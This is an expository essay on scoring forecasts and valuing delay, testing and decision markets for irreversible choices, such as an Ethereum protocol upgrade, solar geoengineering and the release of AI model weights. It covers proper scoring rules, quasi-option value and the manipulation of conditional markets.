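# Aggregating Judgment on Irreversible Decisions Before Their Outcomes Are Known

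## Why these decisions defeat ordinary forecasting

An irreversible decision is one that nobody can undo, or that people can undo only with losses comparable to the harm it caused. People facing such a decision usually turn to forecasters and experts because they don't yet know the outcome. Research on forecasting offers good methods for telling sound judgment from unsound, but nearly all of them compare predictions with outcomes. For an irreversible decision, that comparison comes too late, because the evidence about whether the decision was right arrives after the commitment point, the moment after which nobody can undo it, and sometimes never arrives.

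### A software upgrade as an example

Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger that thousands of independently run computers keep in sync by following the same rules. It also runs smart contracts, small programs that hold and move money without an operator. To change the rules, developers publish new software and set a time for the whole network to switch to it at once. The next such upgrade is Glamsterdam. The Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that coordinates much of the development, gave 6 October 2026 in its *Protocol Announcements* as the date for the upgrade's first trial on a long-lived test network, Sepolia. On 22 October it postponed the trial on a second one, Hoodi, without setting a new date.

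Part of Glamsterdam changes how much gas, the unit in which users pay for computation, certain operations cost. Adding new data to the ledger and reading old data will both become more expensive, so that the network can raise its capacity to a target of roughly three times the present base throughput without overloading the computers that store all the data. A forecaster might have asked in advance how many existing contracts would fail under the new prices, and that question can be approximately answered. Developers replayed past transactions under the new prices for the Ethereum Foundation's *Glamsterdam Repricing Impact for Smart Contract Developers* (2026) and sorted the results. Most came out the same. Some succeeded with small differences, and some ran out of gas but went through with a higher limit. The rest failed even with a much higher limit, typically because a contract's author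 had written a fixed amount of gas into the code.

But replay uses transactions that people sent under the old prices, so the data can't include what users, builders and attackers will do under the new ones.

Bets on an upgrade tend to be narrower still. For Fusaka, the upgrade before Glamsterdam, traders on the betting site Polymarket exchanged about $138,000 on a single question, which the data site Struct reproduces. "Yes" bets paid out if Fusaka was live and functioning on the main network by the end of 31 December 2025. It went live on 3 December, and those who had bet on it collected. Their win didn't show that Fusaka was a good idea. A bet on that would have to be settled by whether users were better off some years later than they would have been under the old rules or a different version of the upgrade, which no ledger or news report will ever record.

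### From a question to a score

Ordinary forecasting has four steps. Someone writes a question with a definite answer and a date, and forecasters give probabilities. On that date, the organisers observe the outcome and settle the question, a step called resolution. Each forecaster then receives a score.

The most familiar score comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it. The form now usual for yes-or-no questions, which the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* sets out, is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

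Brier score = (1/n) Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here n is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability a forecaster gave on question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Suppose one forecaster had given Fusaka a 0.9 chance of going live by the end of 2025, and another had given it 0.6. It did go live, so the first scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and the second scores (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If a late bug had pushed the upgrade into January, the scores would have been 0.81 and 0.36, and the second forecaster would have scored better.

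Brier's original score adds the squared errors for every category, both rain and no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern score on a yes-or-no question. In his worked example, ten rain forecasts score 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill who said 30 per cent every time would have scored 0.42.

Brier worried about hedging. Forecasters who know the scoring formula may focus on it instead of the weather and report something other than what they believe. A proper scoring rule removes this incentive by giving forecasters a score or payment that they maximise, on average, by reporting their true beliefs. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) write S(P, Q) for the score that a forecaster expects when she reports P and believes Q. They call the rule proper if S(Q, Q) ≥ S(P, Q) for every P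 and Q, and strictly proper if only the honest report reaches the maximum. They count higher scores as better, but according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the recent literature counts lower scores as better, as with the Brier score. Changing the sign of the score converts one convention to the other.

A line of algebra is enough to show that the Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability q, and who reports p, expects a penalty of

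q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

Her report cannot change the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when p = q. If she believes 0.7, her expected penalty is 0.21 for an honest report and 0.30 for a bold report of 1. Scoring her by the plain distance between forecast and outcome would reward exaggeration, though it looks just as sensible. Her expected penalty would then be 0.42 for reporting 0.7 and only 0.30 for reporting 1. The algebra assumes that she will receive her score whichever way the event goes.

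Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and checking it takes a series of forecasts. Brier compared 85 forecasts with the weather that followed. When forecasters had put the chance of rain at 80 per cent or more, it rained about half of the time, so anyone using those forecasts would have known to lower them. Nobody can make that correction for a decision made only once. A forecaster who gives a 90 per cent chance of success and then sees a failure may be badly calibrated, or may have seen the one failure in ten that a 90 per cent forecast implies.

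A measure that nobody has tried before has no base rate, so a forecaster without skill cannot follow Brier's advice to quote the long-run frequency, as they could for rain. A good record on other questions helps, though less directly than one might hope. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of questions reflect both the forecaster's ability and how predictable the events were.

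### How a decision shuts off the evidence

An irreversible decision can break the path from question to score in three places.

One reason ordinary forecasting fails here is that nobody observes the outcome of the rejected option. The value of a decision is the difference between the outcome of the chosen option and the outcome the rejected one would have had. Forecasts about the rejected option therefore never resolve, and a market that takes bets on both options has to void the bets on the rejected one. When a decision is reversible, people can work around this by trying both options. A website owner can show two designs to two groups of visitors, and a shopkeeper can try longer hours in spring and return to the old ones in summer. An irreversible upgrade to a whole network allows neither comparison, because it leaves no second group and cannot be undone.

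Even the chosen option may have a late outcome, one observed only after the commitment point. Scores computed then show who judged well and may help the next committee decide whom to listen to, but they cannot correct the decision that the forecasts were about. Operators know within minutes if a faulty upgrade stops the network, but they may need years to notice that an upgrade is gradually driving out small operators. Long delays also weaken the incentive to be careful, since few people will work hard for a score they will receive in thirty years.

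The remaining break is the lost settlement, in which the outcome destroys the means of learning it or of paying out on it. The Fusaka bet had a mild version. Its primary source for resolution was the Ethereum blockchain itself, the very thing that a bad upgrade would have damaged, although the rules did allow credible news reports as a fallback. In the extreme version nobody is left to pay the forecaster who predicted the catastrophe, and then a proper scoring rule stops being proper. Take a forecaster who believes that a decision will lead to catastrophe with probability q, who reports p, and who receives a Brier score only if there is no catastrophe. Her expected penalty shrinks to

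(1 − q)p²

which is smallest at p = 0, whatever she believes. If she thinks the danger is 20 per cent, saying so costs her 0.032 on average and reporting zero costs her nothing. So a forecaster who cares only about her score does best to report that there is no danger at all, and this happens on exactly the questions where a warning would be worth most.

### Kinds of irreversibility

How much irreversibility hampers forecasting depends on what makes the decision hard to undo. The legal scholar Sunstein (2008) points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that every decision is irreversible in one sense, because time runs one way. A government that builds a highway in May cannot return to that May. The word "irreversible" is therefore useful only if it means something narrower.

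The plainest kind of irreversibility is physical, where nobody can restore the earlier state, or doing so is extremely difficult on the timescale that matters. Sunstein treats this as a continuum that depends on how much it would take to go back. People can replant a forest at some expense, but they cannot bring back someone killed by air pollution. He also considers how serious the loss is, since losing a wisdom tooth is permanent but does not call for special precautions.

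Economists use "irreversible" in a different sense, to describe decisions with sunk costs. A company cannot recover money spent on advertising or on fitting out a factory, and office equipment usually resells for far less than it cost, whereas a buyer of bonds can sell them again. A decision may be irreversible in this sense without leaving any lasting physical trace.

Some losses cannot be measured on a common scale. Sunstein argues that people who object to the extinction of a species do not value it in the way they value money, and that no sum is its equivalent. A later paper, *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018), adds that attempts at repair may fall short and that outsiders may never know whether they did. Both points make forecasts harder to score, because scoring requires an outcome that everyone agrees how to measure. Two experts who foresee the same physical result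 may still disagree about whether the decision turned out badly.

Irreversibility can also be social or political. A step may be technically easy to reverse but stay in place because people have come to depend on it. Firms build products on the new rules, an agency grows up around the programme, and other countries that have copied it see no reason to stop. An Ethereum upgrade is irreversible mostly in this way and economically. Developers could write software that restores the old rules, but by then users would have moved money and written contracts under the new ones. This kind of irreversibility is probably the hardest to plan for, because its commitment point has no date and a programme can pass it before anyone notices.

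Refusing to act can be irreversible too, so irreversibility, as Sunstein writes, "might well lie on all sides". Some of the greenhouse gases that a country emits while it waits for better evidence will stay in the atmosphere for centuries. But the capital it spends on cutting emissions can't be recovered, and turning to nuclear power instead brings other long-lasting risks. Ethereum faces a smaller version of the same problem. While developers hold Glamsterdam back, users keep adding data to the ledger at the old, lower prices, and the network's computers have to keep storing it. Delay is useful when it brings information, but decision makers who keep waiting never see what would have happened if they had acted.

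### Where the problems fall, and what can be learned sooner

After a protocol upgrade such as Glamsterdam, no one can observe what would have happened without it, because there is no second Ethereum with the same users still running the old rules. Faults that halt the network show up at once, while slower economic effects become known only later. Only an extreme failure would prevent forecasts from being settled.

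Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, in most proposals by releasing fine particles into the stratosphere. Forecasts of its effects would be very hard to check, because there is no untreated Earth for comparison and scientists might need decades to separate the effects on regional rainfall from ordinary variation. Only in the worst scenarios would it become impossible to settle the forecasts at all.

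Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A developer can withdraw a model it offers only as an online service, but it cannot recall the copies once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Forecasting the effects of publishing the weights runs into all three problems: nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had held the model back, misuse may come to light long after the release, and some of the catastrophes researchers worry about would leave no one to score the forecasts.

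In 2016, health authorities around the world withdrew one of the three virus types from the oral polio vaccine. The outcome of this switch also came late, but it is now known, which provides a rare chance to compare the preparations with the result.

Decision makers can ask for more than a single probability, and they can often gather some evidence before they commit. In scenario elicitation, experts describe the paths by which a decision could turn out well or badly and estimate the likelihood of each step. A staged rollout introduces a change to successively larger groups, with a check between stages. A reversible trial tests the change, or a smaller version of it, in a way that people can stop and undo.

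Ethereum's test networks are meant to be used for trials of this last sort, but some trials go wrong. Beiko (2025), in *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates*, reported that the trial of Pectra, the upgrade before Fusaka, had exposed configuration faults in the software that operators run. The Sepolia test network recovered fully, but on Holesky the recovery mechanism pushed out so many validators (the participants who vote on the state of the ledger) that clearing the exit queue would take about a year. Developers found the faults without risking anyone's money, but the trial itself was slow to undo.

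## What waiting and testing are worth

Even a trial that finds faults safely, as the one on Holesky did, takes time and money and delays the decision. In the 1970s, economists studying the development of wild land asked whether the information is worth the delay and expense.

### Act now, or keep the option open

The standard model comes from Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and the economist Claude Henry published a similar model the same year. It has two periods. In the first, the owner of a wilderness either develops it or leaves it alone. Development is permanent, but if she leaves the land alone, she can choose again in the second period. She learns how much the wild land will be worth in the second period after her first choice and before her second. The owner is risk neutral, meaning that she cares only about her average gain,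 so the case for waiting doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

A conventional cost-benefit study would compare developing now with preserving for good, which leaves out the option of preserving now and deciding later. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a cost-benefit manual, gives the example of a forest that could be turned into farmland in either of two periods. If the forest turns out to hold something valuable, such as useful genetic material, keeping it through both periods yields 320. If it doesn't, keeping it yields 60. Keeping it for one period and then farming yields 140 in either case. An owner who waits can therefore get 320 in the good case and 140 in the bad one, while an owner who has committed to permanent preservation gets 320 or 60.

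Quasi-option value is the extra value of not yet committing that comes from being able to learn first. To isolate it, Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, in effect compares three owners who all hold off in the first period. One thinks the choice is now or never, so for her holding off means never acting. Another knows that she can act later but expects to learn nothing in the meantime. The last expects to know more by then. Quasi-option value (QOV) is what holding off is worth to the owner who expects to learn, minus what it is worth to the one who can act later but expects to learn nothing. The simple option value (SOV) is the worth of being able to act later at all, even without learning. Acting now is better than waiting only if

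NPV > QOV + SOV

where NPV, the net present value, is the expected gain from acting now rather than never.

In Traeger's example, a project costs 1 and pays back either 4 or nothing, with equal chances, so acting now is worth 1 on average. An owner who waits a period values the later payoffs and costs at a fraction β of what they would be worth now. If she will learn nothing by waiting, the postponed project is worth β. If she will learn the payoff before deciding, she goes ahead only in the good case, which has a one-half chance and a net gain of 3, so the postponed project is worth 1.5β. SOV is therefore β and QOV is 0.5β, and waiting is better when 1.5β exceeds 1, or when β is above 2/3.

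Financial economists use a different option value, which Dixit and Pindyck popularized in *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). It is the value of an investor's best choice when she can wait and learn, minus the value of her best choice when she must decide now or never. In Traeger's example it equals 1.5β − 1, or zero if that is negative. With β at 0.9, the quasi-option value is 0.45 and the Dixit–Pindyck value is 0.35, and she should wait under both rules. With β at 0.5, the quasi-option value is 0.25 but the Dixit–Pindyck value is zero, and she should act now. A positive Dixit–Pindyck value is therefore enough reason to wait, but a positive quasi-option value is not, because it measures what learning adds once she has already decided to wait.

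Writers do not use these names consistently. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as the expected value of waiting minus the better of the two immediate commitments, which is nearly the Dixit–Pindyck value. It also warns analysts against adding quasi-option value to a project's benefits as a separate item, like timber or tourism. An analyst who has compared waiting with acting, and allowed for what she will learn, has already counted it.

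### The value of an imperfect test

In the two-period model, the owner learns the whole truth for free. Tests are rarely that good. The important property of an imperfect test is its detection probability, d, the chance that it reveals a serious fault before the commitment point.

Take an action that gains 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 60 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 6 = 3. Now suppose that a test comes first, that it gives no false alarms, and that the decision maker drops the plan if the test finds the fault. She keeps the whole expected gain of 9, and she suffers the loss only when the fault is there and the test misses it, which happens with probability 0.1(1 − d). The plan is then worth

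9 − 6(1 − d) = 3 + 6d

The value of the information is the difference, 6d. If the test costs 1, it is worth running only if d exceeds 1/6. A test that would catch one serious fault in ten doesn't meet that threshold. A clean result is also less reassuring than people tend to think. With d at 0.5, it lowers the chance of a fault from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent.

False alarms make a test less valuable. If a sound plan sets off an alarm with probability f, and the decision maker drops the plan after every alarm, she loses 9f on average and the total falls to 3 + 6d − 9f. A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent would nearly double the required detection probability, from 0.17 to 0.32. Being able to repair the fault makes a test more valuable. If engineers can fix the fault at little cost and then go ahead, as they often can with software, the total rises to 3 + 7d.

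If the chance of a fault is 0.2 instead of 0.1, acting at once is worth 8 − 12 = −4, so without a test the decision maker would do nothing. With a test, going ahead after a clean result is worth −4 + 12d overall. Unless d is above 1/3, she has nothing to gain by going ahead even after a clean result, so the test is worthless even if it is free. At a price of 1, d has to exceed 5/12. A riskier plan can therefore need a much better test, because a clean result now has to justify a plan she would otherwise reject, whereas before she would have acted without a test. *Quasi-Option Value* (Graham-Tomasi, 1993) finds a similar condition in the economics of natural resources, where the prospect of learning changes today's choice only if some of the possible news would favour development and some would count against it.

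Few studies have measured how much learning is worth in practice, and their results differ. The OECD chapter describes a study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues in which uncertainty justified some additional conservation, but far less than settling ordinary questions of value did, such as what the forests are worth to the rest of the world. It also describes a survey of 158 people about cleaner water at Clear Lake in Iowa, in which waiting a year to learn more was worth over 75 per cent of the total they would pay. The Iowa figure is weak evidence of how large the value of waiting is, because the sample is small and the answers are hypothetical. Such variation between studies may be normal. Pannell Discussions' *The value of a non-market value* (2025) reports a case study of surveys that put a money value on environmental benefits, in which the net value of the information varied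 widely with the scale of the project, what people already knew, and the accuracy and cost of the method.

Methods as different as an expert panel, a test network and a limited release all have some chance of exposing a serious fault while there is still time to stop. They should be compared by their detection probability, d. This must be the probability of detecting faults that would matter, since a test can find hundreds of small defects and still have almost no chance of finding the one that would cause a loss of 60.

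### Learning that comes only by acting

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whatever the owner does. This is true of some information. Botanists keep studying rainforests whether or not a particular valley is logged, and cryptographers keep looking for weaknesses in an algorithm whether or not a network has adopted it.

Other information comes only from carrying out the plan. In Graham-Tomasi's example, finding out how much oil lies under a wilderness requires drilling, which is already a form of development. In such cases, waiting has a detection probability of zero, so its quasi-option value is also zero, and the plan's original worth of 3 is simply received later. Waiting also can't fill the gap in Ethereum's replays of old transactions, because attackers have no reason to respond to prices that are not in force.

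It is then sensible to act on a small scale first. Attanasi and Montesano (2010), in *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty*, trace this idea to two 1984 papers, one by Miller and Lad and the other by Freeman. Freeman assumed that any development, however slight, reveals everything. If so, preserving the whole area is never best, because developing a tiny corner sacrifices almost nothing and settles the question. Attanasi and Montesano consider this assumption too optimistic and let the chance of learning rise with the amount developed. For example, a deeper well is more likely to show whether there is oil, and felling a few trees reveals little about whether a species will die out.

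A rough version of their trade-off fits the worked example. Suppose that the decision maker first tries the action on a share s of the whole, and that the trial exposes a fault with probability d. If there is a fault, she loses 60s in the trial, and she loses the rest only if the trial misses it. The plan is worth

3 + 6d(1 − s)

before the cost of running the trial. A trial on a tenth of the users that catches half of the serious faults adds 2.7. One on half of the users that catches 80 per cent adds only 2.4, because by the time it finds the fault half of the damage has been done. The formula assumes that harm stays inside the trial and grows in proportion to its size. An infection that spreads would break the first assumption, and a fault that appears only when everyone is using the system breaks the second and keeps d low in any small trial.

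Attanasi and Montesano also find that the chance to learn by acting can make a decision maker more cautious. Someone who would otherwise develop the whole area at once may develop part of it, see what happens, and end up preserving more.

Holding back can also be a test. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, note that if the main uncertainty is what uncontrolled pollution does to a lake, leaving it uncontrolled produces the evidence. That weakens the case for early control. If the main uncertainty is how well controls work, imposing them produces the evidence, and the case for early control becomes stronger. Anyone who invokes the value of waiting should therefore be able to name the information they expect and explain why it would arrive without the action.

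### When waiting closes options too

Arrow and Fisher's landowner loses nothing permanently by leaving the land alone for one more period. For many other decision makers, refusing to act can also be irreversible, as it is with greenhouse gas emissions. Messina and Bosetti (2003) treat land this way too, with sunk costs in regulating and conserving it as well as in developing it.

Fisher and Hanemann analyzed a case where inaction is the irreversible choice. Sewage feeds algae in a lake, and the trout decline. Even after the sewage stops, nutrients keep cycling through the sediment, and another species may have replaced the trout by then, so the lake may never return to its earlier state. An authority can switch off a treatment plant if it later learns that the lake was in no danger, but it cannot bring the trout back if it does nothing and later learns that the lake was close to permanent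 damage.

They call a period critical if an authority that fails to act in it would never find it worth acting later, whatever it learned. Information that arrives after a missed critical period is worthless because it can't change what the authority does. The prospect of learning therefore strengthens the case for acting now. This reverses the usual conclusion but follows the same logic, since the flexible choice deserves a premium and acting is the flexible choice here. When the damage is delayed or wears off over time, they find that the prospect of learning can favor either acting now or waiting.

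Delay can quickly overturn a case for testing. In the original example, a free test with d = 0.5 raises the value of the plan from 3 to 6. Suppose the test takes a year and there is a 20 per cent chance that the opportunity disappears in the meantime. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, which is still more than 3. But if losing the opportunity also does harm worth 20, waiting is worth only 4.8 − 4 = 0.8, and the decision maker should act at once without testing, even though the test is as good as before.

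### Whether expecting to learn should make people cautious

Economists use the term "irreversibility effect" for the idea that people who expect to know more next year should keep more options open this year. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that this holds in some settings but not in others.

When a choice is all-or-nothing, acting is final, and waiting leaves both options open, anyone who would wait when expecting poor information will always wait when expecting better information. Better information cannot change the value of acting now, because no later choice remains in which to use it, and it can only raise the value of waiting or leave it the same.

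When people choose an amount, whether expecting better information leads them to choose more or less depends on the problem. Epstein considers how much a slightly larger first-period choice, x, would add to the best average outcome still attainable. This addition depends on what the decision maker believes by the second period. Better information spreads those beliefs out, towards a confident yes or a confident no, and the average of a convex (upward-curving) function rises when its inputs spread out. So if the addition is convex in beliefs, people who expect better information choose more x. If it is concave, they choose less, and if it is neither, the effect depends on the particular information. Epstein shows that the function is convex for a planner deciding how much farmland to leave unpaved, so a planner who expects better information paves less, as intuition suggests.

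Expecting to learn more later can lead a person to save less now, even though saving keeps her options open. Suppose she divides her wealth over three periods, and before the second she will learn something about the return on her later savings. She can't get back money she has spent, so she has a reason to save more now and decide what to do with it once she has learned more. But the information also makes her future better on average, which is a reason to worry less about it and spend more now. In Epstein's model, the result depends on her relative risk aversion, a measure of how much she dislikes gambling with a given share of her wealth. Expecting to learn makes her save more if this measure is below 1, less if it is above 1, and the same amount if it is exactly 1.

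Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) derive a related condition for when expected scientific progress justifies using less of a potentially harmful substance before scientists know how harmful it is. People's prudence, the strength of their motive to save against an uncertain future, must be more than twice their absolute risk aversion. A person with constant relative risk aversion should therefore cut back early only if her coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1, the same threshold as in Epstein's savings problem. Gollier, Jullien and Treich call the conditions "quite restrictive but plausible".

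Defenders of the irreversibility effect think the exceptions are narrow. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, accept that it fails in the savings problem, but they use simulations to trace the failure to an unwillingness to move consumption between periods rather than to risk aversion as such. They reject another of Epstein's examples, in which a firm must buy its machines before it knows its product's price. Expecting to learn the price can lead the firm to buy more machines or fewer, which Epstein took to show that the effect is ambiguous. They reply that a firm's flexibility is the range of output it can still produce, and that by this measure the firm chooses more flexibility in both cases. Defining flexibility this way preserves the principle and is reasonable for a factory, but it makes the principle harder to apply in advance.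 Salanié and Treich (2009), in *Option Value and Flexibility*, later derived a general ambiguity result, so the dispute did not end in favour of a simple rule.

The exceptions matter less for a network upgrade or for publishing a model's weights. These decisions are close to all-or-nothing, so Epstein's simple case covers them, provided that waiting doesn't rule out any options. The exceptions matter more for solar geoengineering, where governments would choose how much to cool the planet and could adjust the amount over time. Expecting to know more in ten years does not by itself imply that governments should do less geoengineering now.

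### The objection from endless delay

Traeger shows that quasi-option value is never negative, and there is always more to learn. An opponent of any decision could therefore cite quasi-option value every year and postpone the decision indefinitely. The OECD chapter reports, for example, that people often argue for postponing controls on greenhouse gases because the science is advancing rapidly.

The rule for acting already accounts for the value lost through delay. In Traeger's example, this loss enters through β. An owner should not wait if a period's delay would reduce the project's value by more than a third, even though she would learn the whole truth by waiting. In the worked example, a free test whose delay reduces the plan's value by a tenth is worthwhile if d is above 1/18. If the delay halves the value, d must be above 1/2. If further study can't resolve the uncertainty, d is zero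 and any delay that reduces the plan's value is a mistake.

The same limit applies to repeated testing. Suppose each test costs 1 and catches half of the serious faults that earlier tests missed. The first test is worth 3. After a clean result, the chance of a fault is about 5.3 per cent, and a second test is worth about 1.6. After another clean result, the chance is 2.7 per cent, and a third test would be worth about 0.8, less than it costs. The decision maker should therefore act after two clean results. If the second test would miss the same faults as the first, she should stop after one.

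This answers the objection in principle, but only for people who quantify both the harm from acting too soon and the benefits lost by waiting. The harm usually has visible victims, while people who miss out on the benefits may never find out, so a committee that counts only the visible harm will wait too long. It can guard against this by stating before each delay what it expects to learn, how likely the delay is to reveal a serious fault, and what result or date would end the wait.

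## Conditional forecasts and decision markets

A committee choosing between acting and waiting needs a conditional forecast for each option, which gives the probability of an outcome if the committee chooses that option. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces one way of getting these forecasts to his 1999 article proposing a decision market, a set of betting markets, one per option, whose prices inform or determine the choice. He soon used the name "futarchy" for government by the same method, in which people would vote on what they want and use betting markets to choose the policies most likely to achieve it.

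### One market per option

In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues explain the design with a project manager who must hire one of two developers, A or B, and wants the one more likely to finish on time. She opens two markets. A contract in the first pays $1 if A finishes on time, and a contract in the second pays $1 if B does. If the prices settle at 70 cents for A and 30 cents for B, she reads them as chances of 70 and 30 per cent and hires A. She then voids every bet on B and returns the stakes. Once A finishes or misses the deadline, she pays out the bets on A.

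The refund makes the price conditional. A trader who buys a contract on A at 70 cents gets the money back if the manager hires B, so he can ignore that case and think only about how A would do in the job. Without the refund, the price would also depend on A's chance of being hired. But the refund also creates a problem, because only some bets count, and the manager's choice determines which ones.

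### What a choice gives away

A decision maker wants to know what an option would cause, but a conditional price is an estimate of what happens in cases where somebody chooses it, and those cases may be unusual.

Hanson calls this gap decision selection bias. *Decision Selection Bias* illustrates it with a company that may dismiss its chief executive. In a simple numerical version, the company is equally likely to be in good or bad shape, and only the board knows which. In bad shape, its shares will be worth 60 if the board dismisses her and 50 if she stays. In good shape, they will be worth 80 if she is dismissed and 85 if she stays. On average dismissal is better, by 70 to 67.5. But the board will dismiss her only if the company is in bad shape, so traders price the shares at 60 on condition of dismissal and at 85 on condition that she stays. An outsider comparing the two prices would conclude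 that dismissal lowers the share value by 25, when on average it raises it by 2.5. Hanson built his own example as a worst case and, after trying other patterns of values, considers the problem rare.

It may be less rare for irreversible decisions, because people usually test before they commit. In the earlier example, a clean test result lowered the chance of a serious fault from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent. Traders who know that an upgrade will go live only after such a result will quote the lower figure. That figure is right if the developers run the test, but if they skip it because the price is reassuring, the chance of a fault is 10 per cent.

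Hanson's remedy is to close the gap between what traders and the decision maker know. The bias arises only when the decision depends on information that the prices don't reflect. Organisers can therefore let the prices determine the decision, or allow insiders to trade. They should also announce a short, definite time for the decision, so that traders needn't worry about news arriving before the decision.

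The blogger Dynomight replied that the bias can survive even when prices determine the decision, and illustrated this with a two-coin game that Hanson retells. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and there is a 59 per cent chance that it always lands heads. Each coin has a market for a contract that pays $1 if the coin lands heads. A day before trading ends, everyone learns which way coin B always lands. After trading ends, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and voids the bets on the other.

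Before the announcement, A is very slightly the better coin, yet a contract on B is worth far more. If B turns out to be always tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips A, and the holders of B get refunds. If B is always heads, they collect a dollar. Traders can hardly lose by buying B, so they bid it up towards $1. When Bolton Bailey set up the game on the betting site Manifold, traders soon took coin B to 90 per cent, according to the site's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*.

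By the close of that market everyone knew the truth about B, and the prices were sound again. Dynomight therefore described a variant in which the bias lasts until the end. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes at once, and an equal chance that the truth about B comes out. Let u be the price of B while nobody knows. Half of the time the market closes first, the organiser flips B, and a contract is worth 0.59 on average. Otherwise the news comes first, and a contract pays $1 with probability 0.59 and returns u with probability 0.41. So

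u = ½ × 0.59 + ½ × (0.59 + 0.41u)

which gives a price of about 74 cents. If the chance that B is always heads were only 50 per cent, the same reasoning would give 67 cents. Half of the time, the organiser would then flip a coin with a 50 per cent chance of heads in preference to one with 60.

The Manifold newsletter calls the game contrived, because traders know the exact odds, the truth about one option comes out before the market closes, and the prices alone settle the choice. It compares the flaw to gerrymandering, which is a reason to design elections carefully, not to give them up. Hanson accepts that prices in both games are badly biased, but blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, then information arrives, then someone decides. He advises organisers to avoid that order. If they don't know when they will want to decide, they can hold a fresh market just before each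 possible date, with "wait to decide later" as a third option.

Hanson's rule is good advice, but it is awkward for irreversible decisions. Anything that makes waiting worthwhile, such as a trial or an audit, produces new information after an early forecast and before the commitment. Under the rule, only a market held after the last test can safely guide the commitment. An earlier market is useful only if waiting is one of its options, and to price that option, traders have to guess how all the later markets will turn out.

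### Why lying can pay better

The coin traders took advantage of refunds without having to deceive anyone. A trader who can change which option wins can also choose which of her bets count.

Suppose the manager runs her two markets with a logarithmic scoring rule, which is also a proper scoring rule. An automated market maker keeps a current price for each developer, and a trader can move it from p to r. The trader receives ln(r/p) if the developer finishes on time and ln((1 − r)/(1 − p)) if not. The payment is negative if the trader moved the price the wrong way.

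The current prices are 0.70 for A and 0.30 for B, and a trader knows that the true chances are 0.75 and 0.70. A is the better developer, and the manager is about to hire A. If the trader corrects A's price, she can expect to earn

0.75 ln(0.75/0.70) + 0.25 ln(0.25/0.30) ≈ 0.006

Correcting B's price as well adds nothing, because A still gets the job and the manager voids the bets on B. The most valuable thing the trader knows is that B is far better than people think, and she can earn nothing from it unless the manager hires B. So she moves B up to 0.70 and pushes A down to 0.60. The manager hires B and voids the false bet on A. The trader can now expect

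0.70 ln(0.70/0.30) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.70) ≈ 0.339

which is about 55 times what honesty would have earned her. The manager has paid for the information and hired the worse developer.

If somebody pushes A back above B before the close, the manager hires A, and the trader loses 0.044 on average on her false bet. Lying still pays if she thinks there is more than about a 13 per cent chance that A will stay below B until the close. A rival who also knew the truth would have a reason to correct A's price, since B's is already right. Lying is therefore safest in the last moments of trading, or when nobody else has the information, which may well be usual on obscure technical questions.

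Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that, as Chen and colleagues restate the result, no scoring rule can make honesty every trader's best policy in a decision market where the organiser picks the option with the best forecast, even if traders consider only the payment for their current forecast. Chen and colleagues extended the result to every decision rule that can leave some option with no chance of being chosen. If two traders disagree only about an option that the organiser will never choose, any given report has the same expected payment for both, so the payments cannot give each trader a reason to report her own belief.

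### Choosing at random

Their cure is to give every option a positive probability, draw one at random, and divide the payment by the probability that the option had. If an option has probability d and the ordinary score for a forecast is s, the trader receives s/d when the draw picks that option and nothing on it otherwise. On average she receives

d × (s/d) = s

The probability cancels, so she gains nothing by influencing it.

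Suppose the manager gives the favourite a 99 per cent chance and the other developer 1 per cent. The trader who honestly corrects both prices can expect to gain 0.006 from A and 0.339 from B, or 0.345 in total, whichever developer is the favourite. If she pushes A's price down to 0.60 instead, she can expect to lose 0.044 on A rather than gain 0.006, so she again does best by correcting both prices honestly.

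However, the payments grow as the chance of choosing an option shrinks. If B has a 1 per cent chance of being chosen, the manager must multiply payments on B by 100. A trader who corrects B's price would then receive 84.7 if B succeeded, or pay 84.7 if it failed, instead of the ordinary 0.847. As an option's chance of being chosen approaches zero, the organiser's worst possible loss grows without limit. Chen and colleagues calculate the lowest probability an organiser can afford by dividing the largest possible payment on an option, before it is multiplied, by the organiser's budget. With a budget of 10, the manager would have to give B a chance of at least 8.5 per cent.

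*Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) describes tradable contracts for decisions made by a random draw, with larger payouts for options less likely to be drawn. If an option has a 1 per cent chance of being drawn, a winning contract on it pays $100 instead of $1, and buyers get no refund if another option is drawn. Buyers pay in advance, so nobody can default. But if that option had a 70 per cent chance of success, the contract would pay out in only 0.7 per cent of cases. The theory assumes that traders care only about their average gain, and many people would not value a 0.7 per cent chance of $100 at exactly 70 cents.

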